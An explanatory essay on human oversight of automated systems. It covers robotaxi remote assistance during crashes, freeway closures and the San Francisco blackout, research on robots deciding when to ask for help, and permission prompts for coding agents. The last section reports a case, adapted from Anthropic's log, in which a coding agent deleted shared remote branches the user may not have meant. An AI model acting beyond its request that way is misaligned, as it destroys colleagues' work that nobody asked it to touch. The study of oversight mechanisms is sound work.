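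The agent could not have prevented this. At 17 mph, a car travels 7.6 metres every second. Suppose someone in Novi had been watching the video continuously and needed 1.5 seconds to notice the child, decide and press a brake button. With 150 milliseconds for the picture to arrive and the same for the command to return, the car would have travelled almost 14 metres before it began to brake. A help request would have taken longer. McNamara writes that remote assistance isn't meant for avoiding collisions and that the car does this by itself.

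A person could have helped only by responding earlier to the school, the time of day and the queue of parents' cars, rather than to the child. Someone monitoring the car might have told it to slow down further or take another street. A fixed rule about schools at drop-off time could have done the same without a human monitor. The NTSB is still investigating the crash and has not said whether a lower speed would have prevented it.

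### Cars on closed freeways

On 11 November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) quotes the agency's reason, "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones". On 5 November, three Waymos had entered a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets too.

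The public accounts don't establish whether those three cars asked for help. An earlier recall suggests that some cars in similar situations had no reason to. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers six events in Phoenix in April 2026 in which Waymos "did not recognize" ramp closure signs and drove past them into freeway roadworks. The recall notice quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* gives a second cause, that cars wrongly prioritized avoiding other freeway hazards. Such a car might have detected the roadworks and still not requested help, because its software had already ranked the dangers.

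That recall covered 3,871 vehicles. Waymo improved the recognition of roadworks, made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone, and began to resume freeway driving on 25 June. NHTSA's amended *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) adds that the remedy enables "more Remote Assistance capability" once a car has entered a freeway construction zone. A remote assistance agent could then help to get the car out, but it would already be among workers and machinery. To stay out, the car would have to recognise the closure and ask for help early, because at 65 mph it travels about 145 metres during a five-second wait for an answer.

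On 6 November, highway patrol officers were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 while a crew cleared debris. Potter describes in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* how a Waymo edged towards a gap beside the patrol cars, hesitated and tried to get through. The hesitation is consistent with a help request, but Potter doesn't report one, and the highway patrol said it had no contact with Waymo before or after. The officers saw what the car was doing and were able to close the gap with their vehicles because the car was moving slowly and they happened to be there.

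The DMV has set no date for lifting the ban, but will do so when Waymo proves that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Records of any requests from the four cars, including when they were sent and how the agents replied, would show whether Waymo needs to improve the cars' recognition, the agents' answers or both.

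## The San Francisco blackout and simultaneous requests

The remote agent in Austin replied in time but gave the wrong answer. About three weeks earlier, on 20 December 2025, Waymo's agents replied too slowly during a blackout in San Francisco. A fire at a substation run by the utility PG&E had cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. So many robotaxis sent help requests at once that the agents fell behind, and some cars blocked intersections while waiting for a reply.

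### From noon to the suspension of service

Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi passenger services. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from a remote human agent that it can go, and it stays stopped until it gets an answer.

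Waymo knew from about noon that traffic signals were dark, but says its cars crossed the affected intersections without notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 3 pm, it began calling some cars back to the depot because its own buildings had lost power. At about 5 pm, confirmation requests rose far above normal. Human agents took longer to respond, and some cars stood still at dark intersections. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its ride service and hurried to park its cars or bring them back. The filing gives no reason for the surge coming so late, but sunset at about that time may have contributed.

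Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymos were in the blackout area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which the car met the commission's definition of being unable to proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the other 60 or so, somebody had to retrieve it.

Waymo cautions that dark signals did not cause all of these stops. Some cars were stuck in congestion or waiting behind another stationary vehicle, and it would take a review of each case to be sure that the car needed an agent's help to move. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every long stop had happened at a dark signal, there would have been only one stop for every four or five crossings. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, writes that over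 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that is the number of stops, and many cars must have stopped more than once.

The count also includes a two-minute stop and a 40-minute stop equally. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to say how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic.

### What the city recorded

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) combines records from the city's transport, fire, police and emergency departments. The records contain 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The true number was probably higher, because staff were too busy to write everything down.

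Before the surge in requests, a Waymo was already blocking traffic when the first fire crew reached the burning substation at 2:20 pm, and firefighters had to spend time moving it. At 5:14 pm, an ambulance set out for a call near 7th Street and came across a disabled Waymo on the way. Staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders at 5:28 and 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another Waymo blocked a fire unit on its way to a working fire, and a dispatcher who called about it at 5:43 was still on hold ten minutes later. Waymos also blocked seven public transport vehicles, one for 41 minutes.

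City dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline, lasting two hours and 36 minutes in total, and spent most of that time on hold. Emergency calls from the public were about 40% above average that day. Firefighters and paramedics could see immediately which car was in the way, but time was lost trying to reach somebody who could move it.

Most reports of blocked roads came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended service. The cars were still on the road, and many presumably had to cross more dark intersections to reach a parking place or a depot.

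### Why the requests came together

Waymo does not publish its request rate, but Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, disclosed its own in 2023, shortly after it lost its California permits over a crash. Slashdot's *Cruise Confirms Robotaxis Rely On Human Assistance Every Four To Five Miles* reports that Cruise's cars were receiving remote assistance 2–4% of the time. Staff answered more than 98% of requests within three seconds. Cruise had one agent for every 15 to 20 cars, more than twice as many agents per car as Waymo had in early 2026. Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles* quotes a spokesperson who said that cars often requested help before they were certain to need it, so the figures include precautionary requests.

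Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, wrote that the company deliberately overstaffed to handle local bursts of requests, and that a larger fleet would need fewer agents per car. This is right if cars need help independently of one another, because random peaks are then smaller relative to the average in a larger fleet. Suppose each car needs help 2% of the time. A fleet of 300 keeps six agents busy on average but needs 12 on duty to have enough 99% of the time, or one for every 25 cars. A fleet of 3,000 keeps 60 busy on average and needs about 79 on duty, or one for every 38 cars.

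A blackout gives hundreds of cars the same reason to ask at the same time. To see the effect, take a hypothetical fleet with the 3,000 vehicles and 70 agents that Waymo reported in February 2026, and Cruise's 2%. On an ordinary evening, 60 agents are busy. Now suppose that 829 of the cars are in a blackout and each needs 30 seconds of help every five minutes:

| Cars | Share of time each needs help | Agents needed |
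|---|---|---|
| 829 in the blackout | 10% | 83 |
| 2,171 elsewhere | 2% | 43 |
| All 3,000 | – | 126 |

The cars in the blackout alone need more agents than the company has on duty. The queue doesn't grow forever, because a waiting car sends no new requests. If all 70 agents serve a single queue and every answer takes 30 seconds, they can give 140 answers a minute. The average wait, w minutes, settles at the point where the cars send 140 requests a minute:

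829 / (5 + w) + 2,171 / (25 + w) = 140

The wait would be about 6.6 minutes for cars in both Phoenix and San Francisco. If the blackout also caught twice as many cars, doubling both the fleet and the staff would leave the wait unchanged, so the larger fleet would not have the advantage Vogt expected.

These figures only illustrate the mechanism. The 829 cars were probably not all in the area at once, and the real request rates could have been higher or lower.

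The problem was foreseeable, since *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) had already modelled remote help for driverless vehicles as a queue in which many requests can arrive together. It still found that remote staff were a far more efficient use of people than a safety driver in every car. But if 829 cars had each had a safety driver, none would have had to wait for a person to become free.

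Poor management of the queue of help requests can add to the delay. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, noticed that some robotaxis in pictures of the blackout were blocking others. If five Waymos are stuck in a line, answering the fourth doesn't help until the first has moved. A system that treats every car separately might answer them in the wrong order. Smith was only speculating about poor queue management, however, and Waymo hasn't said how it ordered the requests that evening.

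### When waiting does harm

Waiting at a dark intersection is a fairly safe fallback for a car's own passengers, but if an ambulance is stuck behind the car, the harm starts immediately and grows with every minute. The stopped car also adds to congestion, which can trap more robotaxis and produce more requests.

Smith argues that stopping in a live lane where a human driver would not stop shouldn't count as a safe fallback. A system that does this while waiting for help would arguably be Level 3, where a person has to respond, not Level 4. Waymo's cars pull over if they lose their connection, but on 20 December the connection was apparently working and the human agents were slow to respond. The filing mentions no time limit after which a waiting car would go ahead or pull over.

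Each question therefore caused a longer delay as the evening went on, so the cars should have asked fewer. If a question normally holds up an intersection for ten seconds, a wait of 6.6 minutes is about 40 times as long. A car should then ask only if its chance of being wrong is at least 40 times the usual threshold. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution during its early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. With a small fleet, an unnecessary question did almost no harm.

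### Surge alerts and blackout regions

Waymo now alerts its staff when requests about dead traffic signals suddenly increase, so that they can respond sooner. The company can also mark a region as blacked out, which tells the cars why the signals are dark and reduces the number of requests.

An alert of this kind goes off only once the surge has started. On 20 December, it could have moved the suspension from 5:55 pm to 5 pm at the earliest, and the cars would still have needed time to get off the road. Waymo could have gained several hours by counting dark traffic signals instead of requests, since it detected the first dark signals at noon. But that alarm would also go off in small outages that the cars can handle, and each time Waymo would have to decide whether to suspend service and risk stranding customers unnecessarily.

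Marking a region deals with the cause of the surge. In the hypothetical fleet, requests from cars outside the blackout leave 27 agents free, so the cars inside would have to ask about two-thirds less often to avoid a lasting queue. But they would then lose most of their second opinions on an evening when intersections are unusually hard to read. Police officers were directing traffic by hand at some intersections, and a car that confidently applies the four-way-stop rule might drive on against an officer's signal without flagging the error. If somebody marks the wrong area, or leaves it marked after the power returns, every car inside gets the same wrong information.

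Waymo's cars have difficulty with such intersections. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes a November 2026 recall that covered closed freeway lanes and intersections under manual control. Nobody has publicly linked the recall to the blackout changes, but it suggests that a confirmation request is worth keeping wherever a car sees a person directing traffic.

Waymo can also pause service before an expected disruption. Slashdot reports that Waymo paused its San Francisco service again five days after the blackout, when forecasters warned of flash floods and power cuts. This precaution doesn't help with unexpected events such as a substation fire. At the March hearing, Waymo also described a new triage system and more training for its hotline staff, but SFCTA notes that the company would not say when it would be able to respond faster.

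### Mass stoppages in 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis froze at the same time in Wuhan, China. Some stopped on overpasses and elevated roads, and Gioino (2026) reports that passengers were trapped for up to two hours. Police received the first reports at 8:57 pm, and the authorities and the company sent people to the scene, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The police blamed a "system failure", but Reuters (2026) reported the next day that the cause was still under investigation. China then suspended new licences for Level 4 vehicles, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026).

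In San Francisco, most of the stopped cars could eventually drive on. In Wuhan, a fault in something all the cars shared seems to have stopped them directly. If so, extra remote agents might have made no difference, and passengers on an elevated road needed people who could reach them in person.

San Francisco had another mass stoppage on 4 July, after fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of Waymos were stranded in and around the Presidio, a large park beside the bridge, while many people there lost phone service. Koopman told the station that a car without a connection can't get help and Waymo has too few remote assistants to free 100 cars at once. Waymo blamed extreme congestion and hasn't confirmed either explanation.

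Some of the cars ran out of battery and Waymo had to have them towed (Barmann, *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF*, 2026). A car that falls back on waiting for a remote agent can therefore do so only until its battery runs out. The jam also had other causes. More visitors than expected had driven into the city, and the president of the city's Board of Supervisors called the stalled cars one part of a "stew of bad things". Still, the changes Waymo made after the blackout concerned dark traffic signals and would have done little about crowds or an overloaded phone network. In November, several Waymos stalled again, on flooded streets (Slashdot, *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded*, 2026).

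Since the causes keep changing, preparing for the surge itself may be more useful. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026) reports that the mayor asked California in a letter to make companies prove they are ready for large crowds and changing traffic patterns before they deploy their cars. SFMTA wants regulators to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, and joint exercises to test them. In one such exercise, several hundred cars could request help within the same five minutes while some of the human agents are unavailable, to measure how long the last car waits.

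## Robots that decide when to ask

Each robotaxi incident involved only one design, so it can't show how the other would have done on the same street. In a laboratory, researchers can test both designs with the same robot and task. Most such comparisons come from imitation learning, in which a robot learns by copying a person's actions. A robot that has copied only recorded demonstrations makes small mistakes, which lead it into situations the demonstrations never covered, where it makes bigger ones. A person therefore corrects it while it works, and it learns from the corrections. In human-gated learning, a form of continuous monitoring, the person watches throughout and decides when to take over, while in robot-gated learning the robot sends a help request.

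### Learning from a person who watches

In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) taught a car to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. The software drove until a person monitoring it saw it getting into danger. The person then took over and steered back to safety, and the software was retrained on the person's actions during these recoveries. An older method, DAgger, switched control between the person and the software at random, which could make the controls feel sluggish and make the person's corrections worse.

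After training, the researchers tested the software without corrections on a real car with simulated obstacles. The HG-DAgger version had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger version collided once and left the road once, and a version trained only on demonstrations collided once and left the road six times. Kelly and colleagues caution that this was too little driving to establish a difference.

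Kelly and colleagues also used the person's interventions to set a threshold for the software's "doubt", which was the amount by which the outputs of its several neural networks disagreed. They recorded the doubt at each takeover and set the threshold at the average of the last quarter of the values. In simulation, the trained car had 12 times as many collisions per metre when it started in situations where its doubt was above the threshold as when it started in situations where it was below. Designers can thus use a watcher's interventions to determine when a system should ask for help. But the test used the same kind of road and obstacles as the training, and doubt may predict collisions less well in other conditions.

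Kelly and colleagues set the same timing condition in a footnote, where they rule out the method wherever the person "cannot quickly identify and react to unsafe situations".

### Novelty and risk as reasons to call

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, let the robot decide when to call, using two estimates.

The first is novelty, which measures how much a situation differs from the demonstrations. Five networks are trained on different random samples of the demonstrations, and each proposes an action. If they disagree, the demonstrations probably include few situations like this one.

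The second is risk. Another network estimates the probability that the robot will complete the task from its current position, and

risk = 1 − estimated probability of success

The robot needs this estimate because a familiar step can still be difficult. One of the test tasks was to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. Every demonstration includes the moment when the ring meets the cylinder, so that moment isn't novel, but a slightly crooked ring gets stuck there.

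The robot calls for help if either estimate exceeds its threshold. The designer chooses a target rate for calls, such as 1% of the time, and the software sets each threshold so that the estimate exceeded it in 1% of the robot's past situations. This controls how often the robot calls, but not how many errors it makes without calling. A robot that did badly in 10% of situations would still call in only the worst few percent.

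After training, the robot completed the ring task alone in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 49 without the novelty estimate and 49 without the risk estimate.

### One robot and one person

Hoque and colleagues compared ThriftyDAgger with HG-DAgger on three tasks: threading the ring and stacking blocks in simulation, and routing a cable around pegs with a real surgical robot. The table gives successes during training, when a person could take over, and afterwards, when the robot worked alone.

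| Task | Person watches, training | Robot calls, training | Person watched, robot now alone | Robot called, now alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 83 of 83 | 76 of 86 | 57 of 100 | 73 of 100 |
| Blocks | 124 of 125 | 111 of 120 | 56 of 100 | 52 of 100 |
| Cable | 20 of 20 | 19 of 21 | 10 of 15 | 12 of 15 |

During training, teams in which a person watched the robot failed in 1 of 228 attempts, and teams in which the robot called for help failed in 21 of 227. A person who gives one robot full attention can thus prevent nearly every failure, including those the robot doesn't expect. Some of the 21 failures may not have happened because the robot didn't call, since running out of moves also counted as a failure. When Hoque and colleagues later tested the trained ring robots with a person available, each design succeeded in all 20 of its attempts.

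Robots that asked for help learned about as well as robots that a person watched continuously, and better on the ring task. More teaching may explain part of that advantage. On the ring task, the person made about 4,150 moves during training under ThriftyDAgger, compared with 1,700 under HG-DAgger. The person's interventions were long under ThriftyDAgger because it returns control only when the robot's proposed action closely matches the person's and the risk is low.

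### One person and three robots

The results changed when one person had to look after several robots. Ten volunteers aged 18 to 37 each supervised three simulated robots doing the ring task, using four methods in random order. With HG-DAgger, they watched all three robots and had nothing else to do. With the other three methods, they played a card-matching game until a chime told them that a robot needed help. SafeDAgger calls when it predicts that the person would act differently from the robot. LazyDAgger uses the same trigger but keeps the person in control for longer. The figures are averages per volunteer:

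| Method | Interventions | Seconds spent controlling robots | Rings threaded | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger (person watches) | 10.6 | 533 | 5.1 | – |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 448 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 415 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 365 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

Robots using ThriftyDAgger completed 80% more tasks than robots that a person monitored continuously, even though the volunteers were also playing cards. The people monitoring had to pay attention for the whole session, which averaged 793 seconds, more than twice as long as ThriftyDAgger's users spent controlling robots.

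However, help requests did not always work better than continuous monitoring, which HG-DAgger used. LazyDAgger only matched HG-DAgger, and SafeDAgger did worse. The volunteers rated their mental load and frustration from 1 to 5. Both were higher with HG-DAgger, because three robots were hard to follow at once, and with SafeDAgger, because it kept interrupting the card game.

The study provides little evidence about preventing harm, because a ring stuck on a cylinder doesn't need immediate help and the simulator pauses until the person in control presses a key. A 13-minute session is also too short to show the full decline in detection that Mackworth and later researchers measured.

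### Sharing people among a fleet

In *Fleet-DAgger*, Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022) extended robot-gated learning to many robots and several supervisors, as at a robotaxi company. The software gives each robot a priority score and sends the next free supervisor to the robot with the highest score. In the version they recommend, robots that are completely stuck come first, then uncertain robots, then those at risk of getting stuck. At the start of training, stuck robots wait because supervisors do more good by teaching the others.

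With 100 simulated robots and 10 supervisors, this order achieved up to 8.8 times as much success per unit of supervision as the alternatives. But the supervisors were algorithms, and none of the alternatives involved a person watching. The researchers also assumed that a supervisor could switch between robots instantly, which Waymo's agents can't do because they must first look at an unfamiliar street.

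The advantage was much smaller in a physical test with four robot arms and two people. Hoque and colleagues suggest that uncertainty is a poorer signal of whether a robot needs help when people do the teaching. The arms were pushing a block to a target, and several pushes were often equally good. If people choose differently among them, the robot becomes uncertain which to copy and asks for help it doesn't need, since any of them would work.

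### When uncertainty misses the danger

A robot's measured uncertainty can also be low when it is about to crash. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, give an example from a driving simulator. When the vehicle ahead suddenly turned right, an expert would have taken over, but the disagreement between the networks stayed below the threshold for requesting help. In a later curve, the same measure caused a false alarm because the networks disagreed enough to trigger a request although the car was driving well.

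Their alternative, AIM, learns to predict when a person would step in. An expert first watches two complete drives and makes corrections. A network then learns to score the expert's actions low, and the car's own actions high where they differ from the expert's. From then on, the car asks for help when its planned action scores in the top 5%. As the car improves, its actions match the expert's more often, so it asks less often.

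Each method had a budget of 2,000 time steps of the expert's attention. AIM's cars then completed 82% of test drives, compared with 58% for ThriftyDAgger, 61% for HG-DAgger and 84% for the expert. The budget counted every step the expert spent watching, so the HG-DAgger car could practise for only 2,000 steps, while the AIM car drove for 7,700. This is fair if attention is scarce. But the expert was a neural network, which always reacted at once and never got tired. The experiment therefore shows that AIM imitates an ideal watcher well, but it doesn't show that AIM does better than human watchers.

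### KnowNo: asking when more than one option survives

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a method for robots that plan with a language model. The designer chooses how often the robot may fail, and that determines how often it asks for help, whereas ThriftyDAgger lets the designer choose how often the robot asks. KnowNo doesn't weigh the harm of an error against the burden of asking.

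Suppose somebody tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. The language model lists four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model picks the best option by letter, and the software records the probability that the model gives each letter. These probabilities may be badly calibrated, so KnowNo uses example tasks to measure how low the probability of a correct option tends to be.

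The designer collects N example tasks with known answers. Each gets a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct option, so a high score means that the model thought the right answer unlikely. If ε is the permitted error rate, the cutoff q is the k-th smallest score, where

k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. In a new task, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q. If exactly one survives, it acts. Otherwise it asks.

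With 400 examples and a permitted error of 15%, (401)(0.85) = 340.85, so the cutoff is the 341st smallest score. If that score is 0.93, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 7%. If the model gives 55% to the plastic bowl, 38% to the metal bowl and less than 7% to everything else, the robot keeps two options and asks which bowl to use. If the person had said "plastic bowl" and the model gave that option 95%, the robot would keep only that option and go ahead.

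This procedure, conformal prediction, works even if the model's probabilities are poor. If the new task comes from the same source as the examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the ranking. The chance that its score is no higher than the cutoff, so that the correct option is kept, is therefore at least 341 in 401, or 85.04%. Using the 340th score as the cutoff would give only 84.8%. A worse model gets a higher cutoff, so more options are kept and the robot asks for help more often.

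For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues score each example by its least confident step, so that the guarantee covers the entire task. Guaranteeing each step separately would not be enough, because if each of ten steps had an independent 85% chance of being right, the whole task would succeed only about 20% of the time.

### Success and help rates

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on real robots with PaLM 2, a Google language model from 2023. In an office kitchen, a mobile robot picked up objects and put them away or threw them out, with a target success rate of 85%. In another test, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's partly unstated preferences, with a target of 75%. They compared KnowNo with Simple Set, a simpler method that adds options, most probable first, until their total probability reaches a chosen level. They set that level so that both methods produced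 correct plans equally often.

| Test | Method | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Trials with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |
| Kitchen | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Sorting | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Sorting | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| Sorting | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 92% |

KnowNo met both targets for correct plans. In the kitchen, it completed only 76% of tasks because the guarantee covers the plan but not carrying it out, so a robot could choose the right bowl and still drop it.

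KnowNo also asked for help often. For every 100 kitchen tasks, it asked 67 questions, which led to about 25 more correct plans, so most of the questions were probably unnecessary. In the sorting test, the robot completed only 8% of trials without asking. When Ren and colleagues replaced PaLM 2 with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards certain answer letters regardless of content, 87% of KnowNo's plans were still correct, but it asked for help in 86% of tasks.

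The permitted 15% also includes the errors that matter most for oversight, in which the robot acts wrongly without asking. This happens when a single wrong option remains, whereas if two wrong options remain, the robot asks and the person can stop it. KnowNo limits how often these unflagged errors happen but doesn't show when one has occurred. The guarantee also assumes that the person always answers correctly, but Waymo's human agent in Austin gave a wrong answer.

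### An average over tasks and calibration sets

A robot can meet a target of 85% success over all tasks and still fail at nearly every task of one kind. Suppose one task in ten involves the stove, the most dangerous job. A robot that succeeds in 94% of the other tasks and 4% of the stove tasks averages 85%. The designer could calibrate stove tasks separately, but would need enough examples of them and would have to know in advance that they were different.

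The plain guarantee also holds only on average over the calibration sets a designer might collect. With 400 examples and the 341st score as the cutoff, about one set in a hundred would give a true success rate below 81%. Ren and colleagues corrected for this in their own tests by using a stricter cutoff, so that the designer can be 99% sure of reaching the target. For an 85% target, the cutoff is roughly the 357th score instead of the 341st, so the robot asks more questions.

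### When conditions change

A cutoff set from examples is reliable only if the new tasks resemble them. The argument for using the 341st score assumes that the new task is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. If the robot moves to a house full of objects that its model confuses, correct options will get lower probabilities and fall below the old cutoff more than 15% of the time. The robot cannot detect this change from the cutoff.

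*When Environments Shift* (2026) describes how this invalidates the guarantee for robots that plan paths among moving obstacles. It proposes measuring a quantity such as traffic density, generating artificial examples that match its current value, and calibrating on those. This worked in a simulator, but the designer must know which quantity will change.

The robot can also cause the change itself. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers groups of robots that adjust their safety margins as they learn. New margins make the robots move differently, which changes the errors that the calibration measured. A company that updates its robots' software every month has a similar problem and may have to collect new examples each time.

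*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) shows that the loss cannot exceed the total variation distance, which is the largest difference in any event's probability between the old and new conditions. If that distance is 10 percentage points, an 85% guarantee can fall to 75% but no lower. Only changes to the robot's errors count, so starting farther from the obstacles may make no difference. But to use this limit, somebody has to estimate how much the errors have changed, which is hard before the robot has made any under the new conditions.

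### Harder tests of when to ask

KnowNo's kitchen tasks were short and had few objects. Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025), in *AmbiK*, wrote 1,000 pairs of longer kitchen instructions, each with one clear and one ambiguous instruction. An ambiguous instruction might mention "a mug" when there is a glass mug and a ceramic one. The robot should ask if the choice depends on the person's preference, but usually not if common sense settles it, as with whether to wash the vegetables.

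KnowNo and two other conformal methods did poorly. With most combinations of method and model, the robot almost never or almost always asked, whatever the instruction. Having the model label its own answer "certain" or "uncertain" often captured the person's intention better than the conformal methods did. Ivanova and colleagues repeated the original KnowNo test with GPT-3.5 and got a result similar to that of Ren and colleagues, with 79% success and questions in 80% of tasks. This suggests that the harder instructions caused the poor results, rather than an error in reproducing the method.

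These findings are consistent with the conformal guarantee, because a robot that asks every time can meet any target. But they show that the guarantee alone doesn't make the questions useful. The test used GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Llama 3, which are several generations old, and current models probably recognise more of the ambiguities.

The benchmark *YRC-Bench* (2025) tests when an agent should hand control to an expert, in settings from simple grid worlds to a simulated robot arm. Its experts are programs, so the tests are easy to repeat but leave out slow and mistaken answers. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tests the same kind of judgement in software work and penalises needless questions.

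*EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) is closer to the problem of unflagged errors, since it tests whether an agent notices that its work has gone wrong. It contains 41,321 simulated household tasks and disturbs them in 17 ways while the agent is working. For example, a disturbance may undo a part of the task that the agent has already completed. To do well, the agent must check the actual result of its actions, notice that the work was undone and lower its confidence.

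### Avoiding catastrophe by asking a mentor

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study whether an agent could learn a dangerous job safely if it could ask someone for help. Most learning algorithms try everything to see what works, which is unacceptable if a single mistake can be irreparable.

In each round of their model, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor. If it asks, it learns what the mentor would do and does that. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent never sees these probabilities. Its chance of surviving all T rounds is their product, and its regret is

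regret = mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe − agent's chance

Plaut and colleagues want both the regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks a question to approach zero as T grows. The agent would then become almost as safe as the mentor while needing less and less help.

They prove that this is impossible in general. Suppose that an agent faces a million situations spread evenly over 10,000 regions, and may ask 1,000 questions. In each region, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000. The answer for one region reveals nothing about the next. The agent has to guess in at least 9,000 regions and guesses wrong in about half of them, so it takes about 450,000 risky actions. Its chance of surviving them all is

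(1 − 1/40,000)^450,000 ≈ 1 in 77,000

The mentor would have survived with certainty. One question per region would solve this example. But Plaut and colleagues show that if the share of questions shrinks towards zero, there is always a world with enough regions to make the agent fail. In the worst case, the regret approaches 1.

Plaut and colleagues get a different result when the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn. Their algorithm's regret and the share of steps on which it asks for help then both approach zero. The mentor's policy must belong to a known class that an ordinary learning algorithm could learn if mistakes were harmless. This could be a rule with a few thresholds, but not a separate answer for every region.

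The algorithm asks the mentor for help when a situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor chose the action the algorithm is about to take. This is much like ThriftyDAgger's novelty trigger. The algorithm also asks at random, which can reveal errors that the agent would never have flagged, as a supervisor's spot checks can.

The spot checks are frequent. If n numbers describe each situation, the algorithm asks at random in a fraction T^(−1/(4n+2)) of the T rounds. Over a million rounds, it asks in 10% of them if one number describes each situation and in 72% if ten numbers do. A robot's camera image contains thousands of numbers. The proof shows that safe learning is possible in principle, but it doesn't give a practical schedule for asking.

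*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions permanently change their surroundings, a case the earlier paper had left open. Such an agent must also earn a high reward, so it can't stay safe by doing nothing.

The assumption hardest to check in practice is local generalisation. It requires that when the agent copies what the mentor did in a similar situation, the added risk is at most a constant times the distance between the two situations. Whether this is plausible depends on how the agent measures distance. A plastic bowl and a metal bowl of the same shape look almost identical to a camera, but following the mentor's answer for the plastic bowl could start a fire with the metal one. The assumption is plausible if the agent compares material as well as shape and colour; otherwise the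 constant has to be so large that the guarantee is useless. Designers would therefore have to know which differences matter for safety, even in situations they have never seen.

The mentor must also be safe and available. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better not to build the application. In their 2024 model, the mentor answers in the same round as the question, so their proofs don't cover harm caused by waiting, such as when a robotaxi blocks an ambulance while it waits for a human agent.

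## Permission prompts, questions and interruptions in coding agents

In the robot experiments, a person either watched the robot or waited for it to request help. A coding agent's user can do both in one session, and the product can also require approval before risky commands. Companies that run these agents record how people use them, so evidence comes from millions of real interactions as well as from tests.

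### One vague request and three chances to stop it

Anthropic keeps a log of cases in which its own agents went too far. In one example adapted from the log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a program. Some branches exist only on the user's computer, while remote branches are on a server shared with colleagues. The agent listed the remote branches, selected the old ones by a pattern in their names and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the local ones.

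A permission prompt would have shown the user the command before it ran. AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* lists running commands and editing files among the actions that require permission under the agent's 2025 settings. The prompt appears even when the agent would not have asked for help, and the agent waits until the user responds. But the prompt only helps if the user reads the command and notices that it refers to the shared server.

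With a clarifying question, the agent could have asked directly whether to delete the shared branches too. Anyone who knew what they wanted could have answered without reading a command. But the agent would have asked only if it had noticed that the request had two meanings, and it apparently thought the request was clear.

A user who was watching could also have interrupted when the list of remote branches appeared. A user can do this even if no rule applies and the agent has no doubts, but may have only a few seconds between the list and the deletion.

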